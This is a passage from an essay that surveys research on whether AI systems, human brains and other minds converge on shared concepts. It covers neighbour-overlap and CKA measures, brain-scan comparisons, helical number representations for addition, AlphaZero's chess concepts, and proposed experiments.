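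Philosophers and computer scientists have also questioned what the networks are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different material come to resemble each other, but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge on the same representation *of* those probabilities, as in the colour example. Even so, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) is right that researchers have not agreed on what the Platonic object would be.

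### Counting shared neighbours

The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from a measure of shared neighbours. Take 1,001 photographs with captions, one of them a dog on a beach. Find the ten photographs that a vision network represents most similarly to this one. Then find the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to its caption, and count how many items are on both lists. Repeating this for every item and averaging gives the score:

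score = (1 / n) × Σ (number of items in both A(i) and B(i)) / k, summed over every item i

- n is the number of items.
- k is how many neighbours each list contains.
- A(i) is the list of item i's nearest neighbours in one network, and B(i) is the list in the other.

A score of 1 means that the two networks give every item the same neighbours. Two unrelated networks will still score above 0 by luck. B(i) contains k of the n − 1 other items, so each item in A(i) has a k / (n − 1) chance of being in B(i) as well. The expected score is therefore

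k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,000 = 0.01

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision networks using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The highest score for any pair was 0.16, about sixteen times what chance would give, but fewer than two in ten of an item's nearest neighbours were the same in both models. They left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. Their suggestion of convergence rested on a trend: language models that were better at predicting text tended to match vision networks better.

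Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size can create such a trend by itself. Some measures compare all the similarities between items, not just which items are neighbours. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. When networks use many numbers to represent each item and the test has few items, some patterns in one network will resemble patterns in the other by chance. CKA therefore tends to rise as networks get wider, even if they have nothing in common. The neighbour score mostly avoids this problem because its chance level depends on k and n, not on the network's width.

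Another problem is that deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is 768 comparisons. Someone who tosses ten coins 768 times has a slightly better than even chance of getting ten heads at least once. Unlike the coin tosses, the layer comparisons are not independent, because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but extra layers still make a lucky match more likely.

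Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeating the whole comparison many times. They took the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded, called it t, and calculated

corrected score = (observed score − t) / (1 − t)

with anything below zero counting as zero. If the observed score were 0.6 and shuffled data often reached 0.5, for example, the corrected score would be only 0.2.

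Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose steeply with the language model's ability (correlation 0.86). Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic rise with size. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks come to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

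*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that this conclusion mixed up two questions, because the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the researchers used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It compares minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. For 1,001 pictures, a tree has 1,000 links. More capable models shared more of these links, even after correction. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match closely, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

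A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, pointed out that the spanning tree is less global than it looks. It always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of those that the models shared. They also criticised Gröger and colleagues' correction. Correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend, because the threshold rises with some properties of larger models. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA trend kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

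They also explain why an earlier study found that shared neighbours became much rarer with larger sets of pictures. The ten pictures nearest to a terrier may be other dogs in a set of a thousand, but in a set of a million they may all be terriers running on wet sand. Two networks that both group dogs together can easily differ in how they place such specific pictures.

All these studies find that capable networks share more neighbours than expected by chance. This matters more for the question of shared concepts than the dispute about distances does, because two minds can group dogs together and expect them to bark without agreeing on exactly how much a terrier resembles a wolf.

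Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models, including newer ones, in November. With careful captions, the best match between a vision model and a language model scored a little above 0.3, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models reached about 0.5. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge score and its match with vision was much higher with detailed captions (0.66) than with short, noisy Wikipedia captions (0.46). *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) warns that a raw score mixes how well two models agree about a scene with how sensitive they are to the wording of its caption.

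Herbst and colleagues found no significant link between how closely a language model's representations match those of vision models and how well it scores on school mathematics problems, although Huh and colleagues had reported one for older models. This is plausible, because photographs of everyday scenes contain little information about arithmetic. The tests of the Platonic hypothesis mostly concern things like dogs, beaches and kitchens, so they provide almost no evidence about whether different minds would converge on arithmetic.

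### What networks do with what they share

Sharing neighbours may not be enough for sharing a concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs whenever it sees a dog, and occasionally when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent "a dog", in which case the animal sometimes mistakes a horse for a dog, or it might represent "a dog, or a horse in bad light", in which case the animal is never wrong. We cannot tell which from a record of what triggers the state. Likewise, two networks could have the same neighbours for every picture, and we could not tell from this what either represents.

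This resembles Quine's problem about rabbits and rabbit parts. Even if sharing a concept requires only similar groupings and expectations, similar groupings alone are not enough, and a system's expectations show in what it does next. Landau and Keren recommend studying how the rest of a network uses a representation. Some philosophers similarly hold that what a state represents depends on its function.

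In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models from eight families 800 problems on science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the first one where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between pairs of models' internal representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

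Usama and Chang also compared untrained models with random settings and found a similarity score (CKA) of 0.864. Trained models compared in the same way scored only 0.612. Models with similar designs that read the same 800 problems apparently produce similar representations whether or not they have learned anything. Much of the early agreement may therefore come from architecture.

The fall to 0.274 is harder to attribute to width, which could hardly cause so large a difference between stages of the same networks. But the final layers help select the next piece of a word from a particular model's vocabulary, and different model families divide words differently. Some of the divergence may come from putting an answer into those pieces rather than from reasoning.

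Usama and Chang found that the models were generally more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). On mathematics problems the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to do it similarly, whereas there are many ways to reason about everyday life. Minsky would have predicted this. But Usama and Chang thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and they say it needs a separate test.

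### Comparisons with human brains

Comparing one AI system with another cannot show how closely either resembles a person. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans from 49 English speakers, 35 Mandarin speakers and 29 French speakers who had listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their own language. The scans recorded changes in blood oxygen, which roughly track how active each part of the brain is.

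The researchers then took three language models with the same design, each trained on text in only one of the languages. For each listener, they fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from the model's representations of the words, using eight of the story's nine parts, and tested it on the ninth. A formula fitted to an English speaker, using the English model, also predicted the brain activity of French and Mandarin speakers hearing the same sentences in their own languages. Its predictions were slightly less accurate for them than for other English speakers, notably in brain areas that process the sounds of speech.

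The models also resembled each other slightly. Zada and colleagues used half the sentences to rotate one model's representations into line with another's, then checked the match on the other half. Measured against that of untrained models, the correlation rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later middle layers. The English and French models matched each other better than either matched the Chinese model.

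These results are good evidence that all three groups share something of the story's meaning, and that language models capture part of it. They can't show that the models have the listeners' concepts. A fitted formula can use only the useful parts of a model's representation, so a model could predict brain activity well and still contain a great deal that isn't in any brain. The listeners were also all human, and the models learned only from text written by humans.

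*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if size and training push models towards an ideal representation, and brains have that representation too, then larger and better-trained models should match brains more closely. This argument faces the same difficulty, because a model that gets better at imitating human writing might come to resemble the brains that produced the writing even if neither represented reality well.

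The match between one human brain and another is a useful baseline for comparing AI systems with people. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, studied scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. Using different photographs for each person, they looked for a rotation that would line up the overall arrangement of one person's responses with another's. They then tested it on 515 photographs that everyone had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the rotation picked out the other person's response to the same photograph 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent for guessing.

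The same study also tested translating both people's brain responses into the representations of an existing AI model. The right photograph came first 35 per cent of the time with a language model as the intermediary, and 48 per cent with the best of three vision models. An AI model can therefore serve as a rough intermediary between two brains, although matching the brains directly works better. The direct method worked for eight people, who all have the same kind of visual system, and it would be much more surprising if it also worked between a person and an octopus.

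### Adding by turning dials

Addition is a good place to look for differences because everyone agrees on the right answers and researchers can check how a system gets them. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J and two other medium-sized language models and found that the models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and any one circle together form a helix, like the thread of a screw.

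On a dial with T numbers, the number a has the angle

angle(a) = 360° × a / T

so turning the dial by the angle for a and then by the angle for b leaves it at the angle for a + b. Here is what happens with 27 + 45:

| Dial | 27 | 45 | Where the dial ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, so the answer is even |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2, so the last digit is 2 |
| 100 | 27 | 45 | 72 |

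The smaller dials help because 72 and 73 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the dial of 100, and a slightly blurred reading would confuse them. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial of 10 and on opposite sides of the dial of 2. The large dial can therefore narrow the answer to the low seventies, and the small ones can identify the exact number. The line presumably helps to tell 30 from 130, which look the same on every dial.

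To test whether a model uses this arrangement, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its internal state for that number with the state their formula predicts for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the real state and 3.1 when they used a smooth curve instead of dials. The dials accounted well for addition and subtraction, but they did worse than a general statistical summary of the model's states on multiplication, division and a simple equation. Other researchers think language models add using a collection of rules of thumb. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-J and may add differently.

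These models get ordinary sums by combining several kinds of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, though Minsky dismissed such arithmetic as useless for keeping track of things. Few people would think of adding this way. A child counts on from the larger number or carries a ten. Even so, a model that adds reliably arguably shares our concept of a sum.

The dials also reflect human habits. Periods of 10 and 100 are useful to a system that has to write its answers in decimal, and people probably use decimal because they have ten fingers. A model trained on Babylonian tablets, which use base 60, might well have a dial with a period of 60.

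### Chess concepts that people can learn

AlphaZero learned without human data, so it is a better test of whether a mind can reach human concepts independently. McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that chess players already use, such as whether the king is in check or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they took up to 100,000 positions from human games and fitted a simple formula to predict it from AlphaZero's internal state. They repeated this for every layer and at many points in training.

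Formulas applied to AlphaZero's internal activity could at least partly reconstruct many human chess concepts. Most of these concepts were hard to recover until about 32,000 of the million training steps, after which it became much easier. The same formulas did poorly on the raw position and on the untrained network, which is good evidence that the concepts developed through play. One of them was material, a weighted tally of the pieces on the board. AlphaZero therefore formed something that tracks quantity without being taught to count, although the formula recovered the tally only approximately, which is far from showing a concept of exact number.

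Some human concepts became harder to detect in AlphaZero as it improved. After about 100,000 training steps, its later layers predicted a conventional chess program's scores for material and threats less accurately. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across the layers of a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. The networks may rely less on these concepts, just as a master may rely less than a beginner on the fact that a queen is worth more than a rook. The concepts may also still be there in a form that a simple formula can't read.

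*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers looked for directions in its internal state that were consistently stronger along the line of play it chose than along those it considered and rejected. They kept only the directions that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that another program could learn from examples.

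In one example, White has a strong attack against a weakened black king, and most players would continue it by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back row and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and lets Black improve its position, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn such concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then solved new ones. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, gives the percentage of puzzles that each of them solved as AlphaZero would:

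| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 42 |
| Second | 33 | 58 |
| Third | 25 | 42 |
| Fourth | 38 | 44 |

The four grandmasters' average score rose from 24 to about 47 per cent after they studied AlphaZero's solutions. These figures are uncertain because only four people took part and each was given only a few puzzles. Some of the gain may have come from practice, and a comparison group that studied similar puzzles without AlphaZero's solutions would help to show how much. One of the grandmasters failed to learn one of the concepts.

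Encouragingly, people could learn ideas that centuries of chess had not produced. These ideas are not examples of the concepts Wolpert worries about, which humans can never form. But the researchers had discarded anything they could not teach to another program, so the study does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts a grandmaster would be unable to learn.

### New words for machine concepts

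Schut and colleagues taught by example because they found it hard to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent new words for such cases. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and treat understanding a machine as a communication problem. Some new words would be for teaching machines exactly what people mean, and others for naming machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

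In one demonstration, researchers created a new word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both words worked, but people already had the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstration is closer to teaching the model a human concept than to learning one of the model's own. A word can also be useful to someone who doesn't understand it, just as a driver can learn what an unfamiliar button does without knowing how the engine works.

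Whether new words will be enough depends on what people can understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that humans can understand the methods neural networks learn when they go beyond memorising. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and consider it a condition for the success of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by working out their internal mechanisms. The dials for addition support the conjecture, because the method was unfamiliar but took only school trigonometry to understand. However, researchers tend to publish the mechanisms they have managed to understand, so the successes are a biased sample.

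### Shared data, shared world and shared architecture

Two systems may agree because they learned from the same material, because they deal with the same world, or because they have similar designs. If shared data explains most of the agreement between AI systems and people, we should expect little agreement with aliens, who would not have learned from that data. We should expect more if the main cause is the shared world.

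The existing comparisons mix the three causes in different proportions:

| Comparison | Data | World | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained language models (Usama and Chang) | No training, but the same test problems | No experience of one | Broadly similar |
| Vision networks and language models (Huh and colleagues) | Pictures or text, both chosen by people | Same | Partly similar |
| English, French and Chinese models (Zada and colleagues) | Separate texts, all by people | Same | Same |
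| AlphaZero and human players (McGrath and colleagues) | No human games in training | Same rules of chess | Very different |

AlphaZero and the grandmasters are the clearest case of a shared world producing shared concepts, since neither the data nor the architecture can explain why a self-taught network should represent threats to a queen. But chess has 64 squares, separate pieces and exact rules, and AlphaZero has the same goal as its opponents, so it is unsurprising that two good players both notice when a queen is in danger. According to the orthogonality thesis, even very intelligent minds can have different goals, and the concepts of such minds might agree much less.

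Language models are much harder to interpret. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to make systems that think like people, and that certain designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. Either could make systems more alike for reasons unrelated to reality.

An experiment could separate the causes by changing one at a time. Researchers would simulate two worlds, one containing separate objects that collide and can be collected, and the other a continuous fluid like the sea around Atiyah's jellyfish. They would train networks of two very different designs to survive in each world, without any human text or pictures. Some networks would have the same experiences, and others would have separate experiences of the same world. Researchers would then show every network the same test patterns and compare which patterns were closest together in each network's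 representations, correcting for chance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two networks with the same design, world and experiences score 0.50 for how closely their concepts match. If separate experiences lower the score to 0.47, a different design to 0.40, and a different world to 0.05, then the world has the largest effect. If the design had the largest effect instead, an octopus or an alien might form different concepts from ours even in a world familiar to us. The natural latents theorem would be easier to apply to these networks than to language models, because the researchers would know exactly what each network had observed.

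The same networks could be used to test for a concept of number. The researchers would not reward them for counting itself, but in the world of objects it might help to know whether three rivals had entered a cave and only two had left. The researchers could then check whether any network had learned to tell n things from n + 1 for numbers larger than any it had encountered. If one had, that would be much better evidence for Minsky's view than anything a language model can do. The researchers would have to be careful, because a programmed world of neat, separate objects makes counting more useful than it might be in a real ocean.

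A cheaper experiment would be to train a language model on text with every digit, number word and calculation removed, then test whether it still developed a concept of exact number. Removing all information about number would be difficult, since plurals, pairs of shoes and the days of the week all carry some. If the model failed, it might only have lacked a reason to count, like the Pirahã. If it succeeded, researchers would have to check the text for sums that the filter had missed.
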